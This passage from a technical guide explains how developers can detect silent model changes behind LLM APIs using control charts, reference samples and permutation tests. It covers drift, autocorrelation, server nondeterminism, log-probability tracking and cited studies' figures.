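Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) take this idea further in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. At the lowest temperature, most prompts produce the same first token every time, and small updates don't alter it. But when the two most likely tokens are almost tied, even a tiny change in the weights can change which one the model produces. To find such prompts, they sent very short ones three times each and kept those that gave more than one answer. They tried up to 2,000 prompts on each of 131 endpoints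 and found at least one such prompt on 78% of the endpoints. For a given budget, using more prompts worked better than repeating each one more often. Five prompts sampled ten times each outperformed one prompt sampled 50 times.

A developer who picks probes this way should discard the answers from the search and collect new ones for the reference sample. She kept each prompt because its answers happened to vary in three tries, so the search results make the prompts look more variable than they are.

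### Where the reference sample comes from

If a provider hosts an open-weight model, the developer can download the weights and run a copy. The copy stays the same until she changes it, so the reference sample can be as large as her budget allows. For their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues generated 416 million outputs from local models. She can also simulate thousands of charts on fresh local outputs and choose the limit that gives the false-alarm rate or average run length she wants. The bootstrap adds little here, because she can generate new samples instead of resampling old ones.

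Gao and colleagues used local weights in this way for single tests. They compared 31 commercial endpoints with Meta's published Llama weights and found that 11 served a different distribution. They regarded two numerical precisions as legitimate and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α, because if the provider is running either version, the test against that version rejects with probability at most α. By the same argument, the developer can run one chart for each accepted version and raise an alarm only when both are above their limits at the same time.

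However, a local copy of the published weights may not behave as the endpoint did last month. When Leshin and colleagues kept the same model but replaced the software that ran it, their monitor reported a change at the next check. A developer who centres her chart on the local copy could therefore get an alarm on the first day if her servers differ from the provider's. If she only wants to detect changes in the endpoint, she can centre the chart on the endpoint's outputs and use the local copy to simulate the limit, as long as the two vary in a similar way.

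The bootstrap is useful for a closed model because she has only the endpoint's own outputs to work with. Time is a bigger constraint than money. In their study of near-tied prompts, Chauvin and colleagues spent less than half a cent per endpoint on finding the prompts and collecting 50 reference answers to each. But a sample collected in one afternoon can't show how outputs vary between days, and the longer she collects, the more likely the provider is to change the model in the meantime.

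Two monitoring studies give a rough idea of this risk. The log-probability study found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years, or 0.86 a year for each endpoint. In the study of near-tied prompts, 8 of 53 endpoints changed within 23 days, or 2.4 a year for each endpoint. Most of the first study's endpoints served open-weight models and the second study's were cheap, so neither rate necessarily applies to a flagship model. No changes were detected in 6.9 endpoint-years at OpenAI. The table assumes that changes arrive at random at a constant rate.

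| Length of the reference period | Chance of a change during it at 0.86 a year | Chance at 2.4 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks (336 hourly rounds) | 3% | 9% |
| 3 months (2,190 rounds) | 19% | 45% |
| 14 months (10,000 rounds) | 62% | 94% |

A sample of the size in the last row, which the older split-sample limit needs, would probably contain a change.

### A change inside the reference sample

Suppose the provider changes the model halfway through the reference period, and the change shifts one of four features by one standard deviation. The reference mean then lies midway between the old and new levels, so the monitored stream is half a standard deviation off centre from the first day. Mixing the two levels also raises that feature's reference variance by a quarter. At λ = 0.1 and a nominal α of 0.001, the chart would be above its limit about 2% of the time, even though the provider has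 changed nothing since monitoring began.

Zhang and colleagues check for this before they set a limit. They fit the model to the whole reference sample and run the chart over the same data in time order. The scores average zero over the whole sample, so a change in the middle pushes the moving average to one side in the first half and to the other side in the second. If they find a change, they discard the data before it and repeat the check on the rest. For gradual or seasonal drift, they suggest adding the missing variable, such as the time of year, to the model.

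The log-probability study avoids the problem by comparing the latest 24 hourly responses with the 24 before them instead of with a frozen reference, so an old change can't affect the comparison for long. But a slow drift may never make two neighbouring days look different, and a sudden change is visible for only about two days, until both windows contain only responses from after it. A chart with a frozen reference keeps accumulating evidence of a lasting change.

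### A design with four features

In one design, the developer sends 25 fixed probes every hour and computes four averages for each round: answer length, the share of refusals, the share of outputs in a valid format, and the log-probability of the first token (or vocabulary variety, if the API doesn't return probabilities). She picks probes on which refusals and format errors are fairly common. With λ = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the limit is 18.5, from a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. The earlier run-length approximation gives a mean wait of about 1,800 rounds, or eleven weeks, before a false alarm.

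Now let an update shift the round averages by δ standard deviations, after allowing for correlations. After *i* rounds, the moving average reflects a fraction 1 − 0.9^*i* of the shift. If the update coincides with the start of monitoring, and the chart uses the exact covariance for its early rounds, then

E[T²_i] = 4 + 19δ² × (1 − 0.9^*i*)² / (1 − 0.9^(2*i*))

For a shift of one standard deviation, this reaches 18.48 after 19 rounds, just above the unrounded limit of 18.47. For a shift of two standard deviations, it passes the limit after 4 rounds. On a chart that has run for a long time, the denominator is 1, and the delays are 20 and 6 rounds.

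These figures are for a known in-control mean. If she estimates the mean from a reference sample of 336 rounds, the limit has to be about 6% higher to allow for estimation error, and the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation rises from 20 rounds to 22.

A silent update usually arrives as a sudden step and then stays, so there is no slow trend to follow, and the best memory length depends on the size of the step. The table gives the number of rounds until the expected T² passes the limit of 18.5 on a chart that has been running for a long time. "Never" means the expected T² levels off below the limit.

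| λ | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no memory) | never | never | never | 1 |
| 0.3 | never | never | 5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | never | 20 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 78 | 32 | 15 | 7 |

A long memory again helps only with small steps, and it requires a larger reference sample. With 336 reference rounds, the error in the reference mean adds 6% to the variance of the moving average at λ = 0.1 and 59% at λ = 0.01. Allowing for this error lengthens the delay in the bottom left cell from 78 rounds to 114.

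In tests by Leshin and colleagues on models they hosted themselves, a change of model family, a version upgrade, new serving software and a quantized copy were all large enough for their monitor to catch at the next check. Only a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took longer, at 18 checks. They used 800 requests per check, so a round of 25 probes would be much less sensitive. Still, with a few weeks of reference data, λ = 0.1 with the extra memoryless chart that Lowry and colleagues advise seems a better choice than the λ = 0.01 in Wu and Apley's examples. Another option for detecting lasting steps is a CUSUM chart, which Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying with log-probabilities.

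### When to collect a new reference sample

After a real update, the old reference sample no longer describes the model, and the chart will stay above its limit. Xie advises suspending the old calibration after such a break and rebuilding it. Leshin and colleagues do this immediately, making the newest set of answers the baseline whenever their monitor reports a change. That set contains 800 answers, enough to serve as a reference on its own, while a single round of 25 is too small.

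Replacing the reference immediately also causes trouble if the alarm was false. The newest answers are probably unusual, since they helped to cause the alarm, and using them as the baseline makes the next ordinary answers look like another change. A developer with a MEWMA chart should first send extra rounds and compare them with the old reference. If they match, she can reset the moving average to zero and continue monitoring. If they don't, she should start a new reference sample with outputs collected after the alarm.

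She can resume monitoring after about two days instead of two weeks, with 50 new rounds, if she sets the four-feature chart's limit at about 25.5 to allow for error in the new mean, and somewhat higher to allow for error in the covariance too. The expected T² would pass 25.5 about 7 rounds after a shift of two standard deviations, but would never reach it after a shift of one. She can lower the limit towards 19.5 as the new sample grows. In the meantime she shouldn't rely on the old covariance, because an update can change the spread of the outputs as well as their level.

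The old reference is worth keeping. If the provider reverses the update, the outputs will match it again, and the developer will recognize the earlier behavior. The old reference also helps her detect slow drift, which would be hidden if she only compared outputs with a regularly renewed reference. She may need to replace the probes if she chose them because they were near-tied, since a prompt that is near-tied on one model is hardly more likely than any other to be near-tied on a different one.

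Some endpoints keep changing. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored several providers that hosted the same model, Kimi-K2. They detected no changes at the endpoint of Moonshot, which created the model, but nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint detected one. Renewing the reference after each alarm doesn't help with an endpoint like that, so the developer needs either a reference that covers the endpoint's usual range of behaviour or a different provider.

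## What happens when the stream drifts but the model has not changed?

A chart can raise repeated alarms even if the provider has not changed the model. Wu and Apley assume that each new observation is independent of the others and comes from the same joint distribution of inputs and outputs as the reference sample. The provider controls only the outputs. These assumptions can fail if customers change what they ask, neighbouring outputs resemble each other, or busy servers compute slightly different results from idle ones. Xie considers such assumptions hard to justify for deployed language models, because users react to earlier answers, search sources change, and tools feed their results into later prompts.

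Wu and Apley did not test how their limit behaves when the assumption fails. The figures below without a named source are hand calculations that treat the moving average as normally distributed.

### When customers ask different questions

Suppose a chatbot refuses 2% of general prompts and 20% of medical ones. If 10% of the prompts are medical, the overall refusal rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.8%. Then a drug recall makes the news and the medical share rises to 30%. The overall rate goes up to 7.4%, although the chatbot treats every prompt as it did before. A chart of the overall rate with λ = 0.01 and α = 0.001 would be above its limit about a third of the time.

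A shift in traffic can also hide a real change in the model. If the medical share of traffic fell from 10% to 5% while an update raised medical refusals from 20% to 38%, the overall refusal rate would stay at 3.8%.

Zhang and colleagues call a change in the inputs covariate drift and a change in the relation between inputs and outputs concept drift. They designed the score chart to detect only concept drift. In the logistic regression from the earlier refusal example, the medical refusal rate is 20%, so the score for the medical parameter is *y* − 0.2 on a medical prompt. This averages zero over medical prompts, however many arrive. On general prompts, *y* − 0.02 also averages zero. Whenever the predictor has the right form, the mean score is zero for each possible input, and therefore for any mix of inputs.

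That protects the mean of the scores but not the false-alarm rate. The medical score is zero on every general prompt, so tripling the medical share triples the score's variance, while the chart still divides by the covariance from the reference sample. In this example, at λ = 0.01, the false-alarm rate rises from 0.001 to about 0.04. The developer can correct this by recomputing the covariance of the moving average from the prompts she actually received, although this step isn't part of Wu and Apley's method. She can do so because the fitted regression implies a variance for each score given its prompt (0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, for a medical one).

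If the predictor is only approximate, drift in the prompts can shift the mean as well. Suppose the developer can't see whether a prompt is medical and relies on a keyword flag, which catches 70% of medical prompts and wrongly marks 5% of general ones. In the reference sample, the chatbot refuses 13.0% of flagged prompts and 2.6% of the rest. When the medical share rises to 30%, the predicted overall refusal rate is 5.1%, but the actual rate is 7.4%. The flag accounts for little more than a third of the increase, and the rest appears on the chart as a change in the model.

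The alarm is correct in a sense, because the relation between the flag and refusals has changed. The change comes from a hidden variable, the topic, and Zhang and colleagues write that concept drift often comes from hidden effects like this. In their example of hospital infections, new staff, replaced equipment or a seasonal outbreak can change which bacteria resist an antibiotic, but none of these is an input to the predictor.

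Wu and Apley prove that, even when a predictor has the wrong form, any change that moves its best-fitting parameters also moves the mean score. But with such a predictor, a change in the inputs alone can move those parameters, and therefore the mean score. For example, fitting a straight line to different stretches of the same curve can give different lines.

Fixed probes avoid the problem if their answers don't depend on the date, but they cover less. Probes without dosage questions will miss an update that affects only answers about dosages.

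A developer who wants to monitor real traffic can adjust for prompt type instead. She computes the refusal rate for each type, then averages the rates, weighting each by that type's share of the reference sample. This gives 3.8% both before and after the drug recall. The adjustment does not correct for changes within a type, so if medical questions shift from opening hours to overdoses, the medical refusal rate will rise even if the model has not changed. Rough labels cause the same problem as the keyword flag, and if another AI model assigns the labels, that model can drift too.

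### When outputs resemble their neighbours

With fixed probes, answers collected an hour apart may still be alike because they share the state of the servers. Let φ be the correlation between neighbouring observations, and suppose it fades geometrically, so that two observations *h* steps apart have correlation φ^*h*. Write *q* for 1 − λ. The settled moving average is

*z*_t = λ(*x*_t + *q* *x*_(t−1) + *q*² *x*_(t−2) + …)

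Its variance is the sum, over all pairs of terms, of the product of their weights and their covariance. Each term paired with itself gives the total for independent data, λ/(2 − λ) × σ². For pairs *h* steps apart, the products of the weights add up to *q*^*h* times as much, the correlation is φ^*h*, and each pair counts twice. So

Var(*z*) = λ/(2 − λ) × σ² × [1 + 2*q*φ + 2(*q*φ)² + …]

and summing the series gives the factor by which dependence inflates the variance:

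(1 + φ(1 − λ)) / (1 − φ(1 − λ))

With φ = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the variance ratio is 1.18/0.82, or 1.44, so the average has 1.2 times the standard deviation the developer allowed for. She meant to set two-sided limits 3.29 standard deviations from the centre, but they are only 2.74 away, which raises the false-alarm rate from 0.001 to 0.006.

| Correlation φ | Actual rate at λ = 1 | Actual rate at λ = 0.1 | Actual rate at λ = 0.01 |
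|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

A memoryless chart keeps its pointwise false-alarm rate when the stream is autocorrelated, since a single observation varies just as much whether or not it resembles the previous one. On an EWMA chart, autocorrelation raises the rate, and the increase is larger with more features. On the four-feature chart from the previous section, φ = 0.2 in every feature raises the rate from 0.001 to 0.012.

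Wu and Apley's bootstrap can't correct for this because it draws scores from the pool one at a time, which destroys their order. The simulated streams are therefore independent even when the reference sample isn't. More refits make the limit more precise but don't correct it. Their experiments could not have exposed the problem because, although the oscillator evolves over time, they restart it from random positions for every observation and treat the whole trajectory as one input. Despite its faults, the older split-sample limit has an advantage here because it comes from a chart run over the held-out data in their original order.

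Refusals and other yes/no outcomes behave the same way. Weiß (2016), in *Control Charts for Time-Dependent Categorical Processes*, gives formulas for outcomes that tend to repeat, as refusals would if a customer kept rephrasing a forbidden request. The expected number of refusals in a segment doesn't change, but in a long segment its variance is about (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times what it would be if the outcomes were independent, or 1.5 times at a correlation φ of 0.2. Weiß also points out that segments taken far enough apart are nearly independent. Probing every three hours instead of every hour would reduce a correlation of 0.2 to 0.008, but would leave the developer with a third of the data.

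Nguyen, Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart*, recommend modelling the correlation to prevent extra false alarms. For a T² chart, the simplest way is to estimate φ from the reference sample and multiply the limit by the factor above. With 336 hourly rounds, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.05. If the developer estimates φ as 0.2 when it is actually 0.3, the false-alarm rate is about 0.003, which is better than with no correction but still three times the intended rate.

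A block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive observations and joins them end to end, so it needs no formula for the correlation. This preserves the dependence within each run but loses it at the joins. With φ = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, blocks of 5 rounds recover about three quarters of the missing variance, and blocks of 24 recover about 95%. In the nested bootstrap, the developer would also draw blocks in the outer loop and simulate streams from the blocks left out. The correction factor *k* should stay about the same at small λ, because dependence inflates the stream's variance and the fitting error by nearly equal amounts. Wu and Apley's theory doesn't cover this version, so she would have to check it by simulation.

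Whichever correction the developer uses, the chart becomes less sensitive, because correlated observations carry less information. In the four-feature design, a shift of one standard deviation took the expected T² past the limit after 20 rounds. After correcting for φ = 0.2, the expected T² levels off at 17.2, below the limit of 18.5, so the chart signals only when random variation pushes T² over the limit.

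### Daily and weekly cycles

Scores can also be correlated because performance varies with the time of day and the day of the week. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a pinned snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They scored 6,930 answers from 0 to 1 and found no trend over that period, but they attribute about 20% of the variance in average performance to daily and weekly cycles. The provider may be saving computation at busy times, though they didn't test this explanation.

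Their own figures make this result doubtful. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so sampling alone should give averages of ten independent answers a variance of 0.260²/10, or 0.0068. The strengths they report for the cycles imply a total variance of about 0.0069. Sampling would therefore account for almost all of the variance, leaving too little for a real cycle to explain a fifth of it. They also found six significant peaks after testing each of about 87 frequencies separately at the 5% level, but pure noise would produce about four.

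There is little other evidence. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports a test of GPT-4.1 over five days that included a weekend. Responses came faster at the weekend, but average performance was relatively stable. Five days are too few to rule out a weekly cycle.

Tschisgale and Wulff recommend collecting data evenly over one or more full weeks, at least daily and ideally every hour. This is sensible anyway, because it takes little effort. A reference sample that covers whole weeks has the right centre even if a cycle exists.

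A bootstrap may still give the wrong limit when the reference sample covers several whole weeks. Suppose a feature swings half a standard deviation above and below its mean over each week. Resampling single rounds captures the extra variance but loses the long stretches above or below the mean, so at λ = 0.1 the false-alarm rate will be about 0.03 instead of 0.001. A daily cycle of the same size would only double the rate, because much of it cancels out in the moving average. A block bootstrap would need week-long blocks to preserve a weekly cycle, and a two-week reference contains only two of them. It is more practical to fit a daily and a weekly wave to the reference sample and chart what remains.

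### Noise from the servers

Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next piece of text, the same prompt often gets different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces most of this variation to changes in the number of other people using the server. The usual explanation is that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order.

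Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round, that order can change the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. The same prompt can therefore get a different answer when the server is busier.

Thinking Machines asked a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens (pieces of text). At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 gave it as New York City. When the company replaced the calculations with versions whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These versions are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000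 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Yuan and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change a model's answers. The effect is greatest in models that reason at length, because an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

This noise causes no extra false alarms if the reference sample contains the same noise as the monitored stream, but the reference may contain too little. If the two Feynman answers came up at random in those proportions, a reference of 50 answers would have a two-in-three chance of containing only "Queens", and the first "New York City" would then look like a change. A reference collected on one quiet night could contain no variation at all. The near-tied prompts that Chauvin and colleagues use to detect tiny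 updates are probably the most prone to false alarms, since a rounding difference can change the answer just as an update can.

### Separating noise from real degradation

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for whether making a model cheaper to run has also made it less accurate. The original and modified models answer the same questions, and the test uses only the questions that exactly one of them gets right. Let *b* be the number that only the original gets right and *c* the number that only the modified model gets right. If the two models are equally accurate, each of these questions is equally likely to favor either one, so *b* behaves like the number of heads in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin. The test reports a degradation if *b* is improbably high. It is an exact, one-sided version of McNemar's 1947 test.

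Comparing the models question by question removes most of the noise. If accuracy is around 50% and the models disagree on 10% of the questions, the difference in accuracy has a fifth of the variance it would have with separate sets of questions.

Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B on 25,282 questions, then repeated the run under conditions that should make no difference. Rerunning it without changes flipped 1.3% of the scores between right and wrong. Using different software, fewer processors or older hardware flipped 2.4% to 2.8%. The test flagged none of these four runs. Four runs are too few to confirm a false-alarm rate of 5%, so the main support for the test is the coin-toss argument. The test did flag a version that stores intermediate results at lower precision, whose accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points (*p* = 0.00002).

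The smallest drop that Kübler and colleagues emphasize, 0.29 points on a 70-billion-parameter model, is weaker evidence. Its *p*-value was 0.025. They flag a model if any of three versions of the test gives a *p*-value below 0.05, so the false alarm rate could be as high as 15%.

The test is also narrower than the chart as a way to find silent updates, because it checks only for a loss of accuracy. One compressed version of the 8B model changed 8.7% of the scores but was no less accurate. The test rightly passed it, but an auditor might well want to know that a provider had swapped it in.

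The test also needs far more questions than the 25 in an hourly round of probes. A customer would need about 15,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point drop at α = 0.001 when 10% of the scores change. Leaving out questions whose scores never change reduces that number. Kübler and colleagues ran one set of 12,032 questions ten times with a little added randomness and dropped those whose score stayed the same every time. This nearly halved the set but kept 86% of the changes caused by a heavily compressed model.

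### An unchanged model for comparison

Kübler and colleagues could run the original model next to the modified one. A customer of a closed API can't do this, but she can send the same prompts to another model at the same times and chart the difference between the two.

How much the comparison helps depends on what the two models share. A local copy of an open-weight model will reveal a fault in her own scoring software, but it doesn't run on the provider's servers. An older model from the same provider may run on them, but the provider could change that model without notice. If the two outputs have equal variance and correlation *r*, their difference has 2(1 − *r*) times the variance of one output. The comparison therefore makes the chart noisier if the correlation is below one half.

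A comparison model also does not fully cancel a change in traffic. If it refuses 1% of general prompts and 10% of medical ones, half the chatbot's rates in the earlier example, the gap between the two models' refusal rates grows from 1.9 to 3.7 points when the medical share rises from 10% to 30%. This increase is half the original shift in the chatbot's refusal rate.

A developer can also accept that outputs will drift a little and alarm only when the drift exceeds a stated tolerance. Suppose she monitors increases in one feature with λ = 0.1 and will ignore any shift of up to 0.2 standard deviations. She raises the limit by 0.2, from 0.71 to 0.91. The false-alarm rate then stays at or below 0.001 for any drift within the tolerance, but after a shift of one standard deviation, the expected average takes 23 rounds to pass the limit instead of 12.

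The tolerance should come from measurements of harmless variation. In Kübler and colleagues' results, none of the four harmless changes moved accuracy by more than 0.14 points, which gives a rough idea of the scale. But those are averages over 25,282 questions, and accuracy on individual tasks changed by more than half a point.

### A baseline that moves with the stream

If the stream keeps drifting for legitimate reasons, any fixed tolerance will eventually be too small. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) studied an extreme case, a group of AI agents that learn from one another. Five agents running on GPT-4o-mini exchanged answers to 50 questions, and the correct answers to ten of these changed over time. A chart with a fixed baseline raised repeated alarms as the agents learned, while one that compared each new value with the previous 200 raised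 few.

The moving baseline has the same drawback as comparing each day's log-probabilities with the day before. Helm and colleagues prove that once a lasting change has filled the window, the chance of an alarm falls back to the false-alarm rate. They also programmed one agent to give a planted answer increasingly often, up to 75% of the time. When it reached that rate within 10 steps, the chart raised several alarms in a row, but when it took 800 steps, the chart stayed mostly within its limits while the other agents' accuracy slowly declined. This is as expected, since during a steady change over 800 steps, the current value differs from the average of the previous 200 by only about an eighth of the total change.

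Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate change and catch every adversary, but they have proved only that a moving baseline can miss a slow adversary.

The choice is easier for a model behind an API, because a pinned model isn't supposed to learn. If the probes are fixed and their answers don't change, a fixed baseline seems the better default, and it would catch a provider moving traffic to a new model over several weeks. A product with memory or live web search is closer to Helm and colleagues' case. Its developer could use a moving baseline to detect sudden changes and a fixed one, with a generous tolerance, to measure the product's total drift.

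### Replaying the chart on unchanged data

All these corrections rely on assumptions, so the developer should test the finished chart on data from a period when the model didn't change and count the alarms. If she has a local copy of an open-weight model, she can be certain it hasn't changed, and she can send it recorded customer prompts in their original order and run the chart over the answers. This reproduces changes in traffic and runs of similar prompts, but not the noise from the provider's servers. With a closed model, she has to set aside part of the reference period for the test and trust that the model didn't change during it.

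A replay of realistic length can't confirm a very low false-alarm rate. The four-feature chart should give a false alarm about once in 1,800 rounds, but eight weeks of hourly rounds make only 1,344, so a perfectly calibrated chart has about a 50% chance of giving none. An eight-week replay would probably reveal a false-alarm rate six times as high as intended, but it could easily miss one twice as high.

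She can learn more from the same data by temporarily lowering the limit to the level for α = 0.05. The statistic on a well-calibrated chart should then exceed the limit about 5% of the time, give or take two percentage points. With an uncorrected correlation of 0.2 in every feature, it would exceed the limit about 16% of the time, which is easy to distinguish from 5%. This checks only the ordinary range of the statistic, so a chart can pass and still be miscalibrated for rare extremes.

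If the chart raises too many alarms, she can replay the same rounds in random order. If the alarms persist, this suggests that the limit is wrong even for independent data. If they disappear, they must have depended on the order of the rounds, so the cause is correlation, a cycle, or a silent update during the weeks when she assumed the model was unchanged.

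## How do tests built for language-model APIs set their thresholds?

Most tests built for language models behind APIs compare a recent sample of outputs with an older one to check whether both could have come from the same distribution. Many set the threshold with a permutation test, which doesn't require a theory of how a model's outputs vary. As before, figures without a named source are hand calculations.

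### How a permutation test works

Suppose a developer has three old measurements, 10, 11 and 12, and three new ones, 14, 15 and 16. Her statistic is the new mean minus the old mean. There are 20 ways to label three of the six numbers old and three new, and the actual labeling gives the largest difference. If the model hasn't changed, all 20 labelings are equally likely, so the chance of a difference this large is 1 in 20, which gives a p-value of 0.05.

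With larger samples there are too many divisions to list, so she shuffles the data at random *B* times and recomputes the statistic after each shuffle. The p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of shuffled values at least as large as the actual one) / (*B* + 1)

If nothing has changed, the actual value is equally likely to have any rank among the *B* + 1 values. The chance that *p* is at or below α is therefore at most α, whatever the sample size and statistic. The 1 in the formula counts the actual division. Chauvin et al. and Leshin et al. leave it out of their formulas, so their p-values can be zero. This hardly matters with thousands of shuffles, but with 100 shuffles and α = 0.001, the test would give a false alarm about 1% of the time.

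The guarantee holds only if the measurements are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as with independent draws from one distribution. Hourly outputs that resemble their neighbours are not exchangeable. If neighbouring outputs have a correlation of 0.2 and the developer compares two adjacent windows of 24 outputs, a test with a nominal level of 5% rejects about 11% of the time, and one with a nominal level of 0.1% rejects about 0.7% of the time.

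The guarantee also covers only one test. A developer who repeats a 5% test every hour should expect 438 rejections a year from an unchanged model. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in a year down to 5% requires an α of about 0.000006. Reaching that level takes roughly 170,000 shuffles per check, because with *B* shuffles *p* can't be smaller than 1/(*B* + 1). Small samples can make it unreachable. Twenty measurements divide into two groups of ten in 184,756 ways, and if the statistic is a distance, swapping the two groups doesn't change it. The smallest possible p-value is then 0.000011, which is above the required α.

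### Log-probability tracking

The cheapest method uses log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues send an API the single letter "x", request one token of output, and record the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate between identical requests because of noise in the servers, so the method compares averages. Let *a*_j be the average log-probability of token *j* in the older sample, *b*_j its average in the newer one, and *m* the number of different tokens in the two samples. The statistic is

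*S* = (1/*m*) Σ_j |*a*_j − *b*_j|

If a token is missing from one response, the method assigns it the lowest log-probability in that response, since its true value can't be higher. A permutation test then converts *S* to a p-value.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. They made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models by fine-tuning, removing some weights or adding random noise to the weights. For each model, they ran 1,000 tests that compared it with itself and another 1,000 for each altered version, with ten samples per prompt on each side. They summarized the results as an AUC, the probability that a changed model gives a larger statistic than an unchanged one, so a value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

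| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of a year of hourly monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing (described below) | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices and correspond to one answer per prompt per hour, so a test with ten samples on each side uses 20 hours of data.

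The intervals for the top two methods overlap, so they differ most clearly in cost. Log-probability tracking was also better at detecting very small changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when Chauvin and colleagues removed only about 0.1% of a model's weights. The algebra questions reached that AUC only when about 6% of the weights were removed, and Model Equality Testing only when half were.

An AUC averages over all thresholds, so a developer can't use it to find the threshold that gives a false-alarm rate of 0.001, or to work out how many changes she would catch at that rate. The unchanged models were probably also steadier than a real API. Chauvin and colleagues mixed their prompts with simulated traffic to reproduce the noise from shared batches, but a commercial provider may also route requests among different kinds of hardware.

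### A survey with a hand-set limit

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints of ten providers every hour for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses. Each hour they computed *S* for the latest 24 responses and the 24 before them, and kept a running mean and standard deviation of *S* over a window of 100 values. They reported a change when *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean, rather than using p-values.

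This is a control chart with a limit set by hand. It plots *S*, its centre line is the running mean of *S*, and its limit is 12 standard deviations above that line or 1.0, whichever is higher. Chauvin and colleagues explain that they had no ground truth, so they required a shift that was large both in absolute terms and relative to the endpoint's usual variation. An *S* of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The survey's detector was therefore much less sensitive than the benchmark's, which had no such minimum.

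Nobody knows the false-alarm rate of this rule. If *S* were normally distributed, a value 12 standard deviations above the mean would essentially never occur by chance. Without any assumption about the distribution, the best guarantee is that it occurs at most once in 145 checks, which would allow about 2,600 false readings over the survey's 42.8 endpoint-years, or about 375,000 hourly checks. The survey found only 37 suspected changes, so even if all of them were false alarms, the rate was 0.86 a year per endpoint, or less than one in 10,000 checks.

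At least some of the alarms were probably correct, since two of the changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. One alarm, at the provider Chutes, seems to have caught a real but harmless change. The text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

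Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. Those endpoints also changed more often. The endpoints at OpenAI, xAI and Azure had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, compared with 34 in 31.5 at the other seven providers. A customer who chooses an open-weight model for its stability still depends on the company that hosts it.

Whether the rule works depends on which 100 values go into the running mean. If they include the latest value, the rule can never raise an alarm, because no value in a set of 100 can be more than 9.9 standard deviations from the set's mean. If they end at the previous hour, a sudden change can trigger an alarm only in the first three hours. *S* rises gradually as the newer window fills with outputs from the updated model, and by the fourth hour this rise has made the standard deviation too large. After three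 hours *S* has reached only an eighth of its eventual height, so it would pass 1.0 only if that height were more than 8. Leaving a gap of at least a day between the 100 values and the latest one avoids the problem.

### Monitoring without log-probabilities

For APIs that return only text, Chauvin and colleagues developed the token-efficient test mentioned earlier, which uses near-tied prompts at the lowest temperature. They prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, a small change in the weights becomes easier to detect on a tied prompt and harder to detect on any other.

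The simplest version of the test raises an alarm if a token appears in the old sample but not in the new one, or the other way round. If *k* tokens are equally likely and the two samples have *n*₁ and *n*₂ answers, the probability of a false alarm is at most

*k*(1 − 1/*k*)^*n*₁ + *k*(1 − 1/*k*)^*n*₂

This guarantee holds, but it needs more answers than the method uses in practice. Chauvin and colleagues collect 50 reference answers per prompt and then three at each check. With two tied tokens, this rule would give a false alarm on 25% of checks for each prompt, because that is how often three answers are all the same. To reduce the rate to 0.1%, a developer would need 11 answers per check. If the tokens had probabilities of 90% and 10%, she would need 66.

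Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a continuous measure in their experiments, the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new token frequencies. They averaged it over five prompts. On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, this method achieved an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, run at temperature zero, achieved 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

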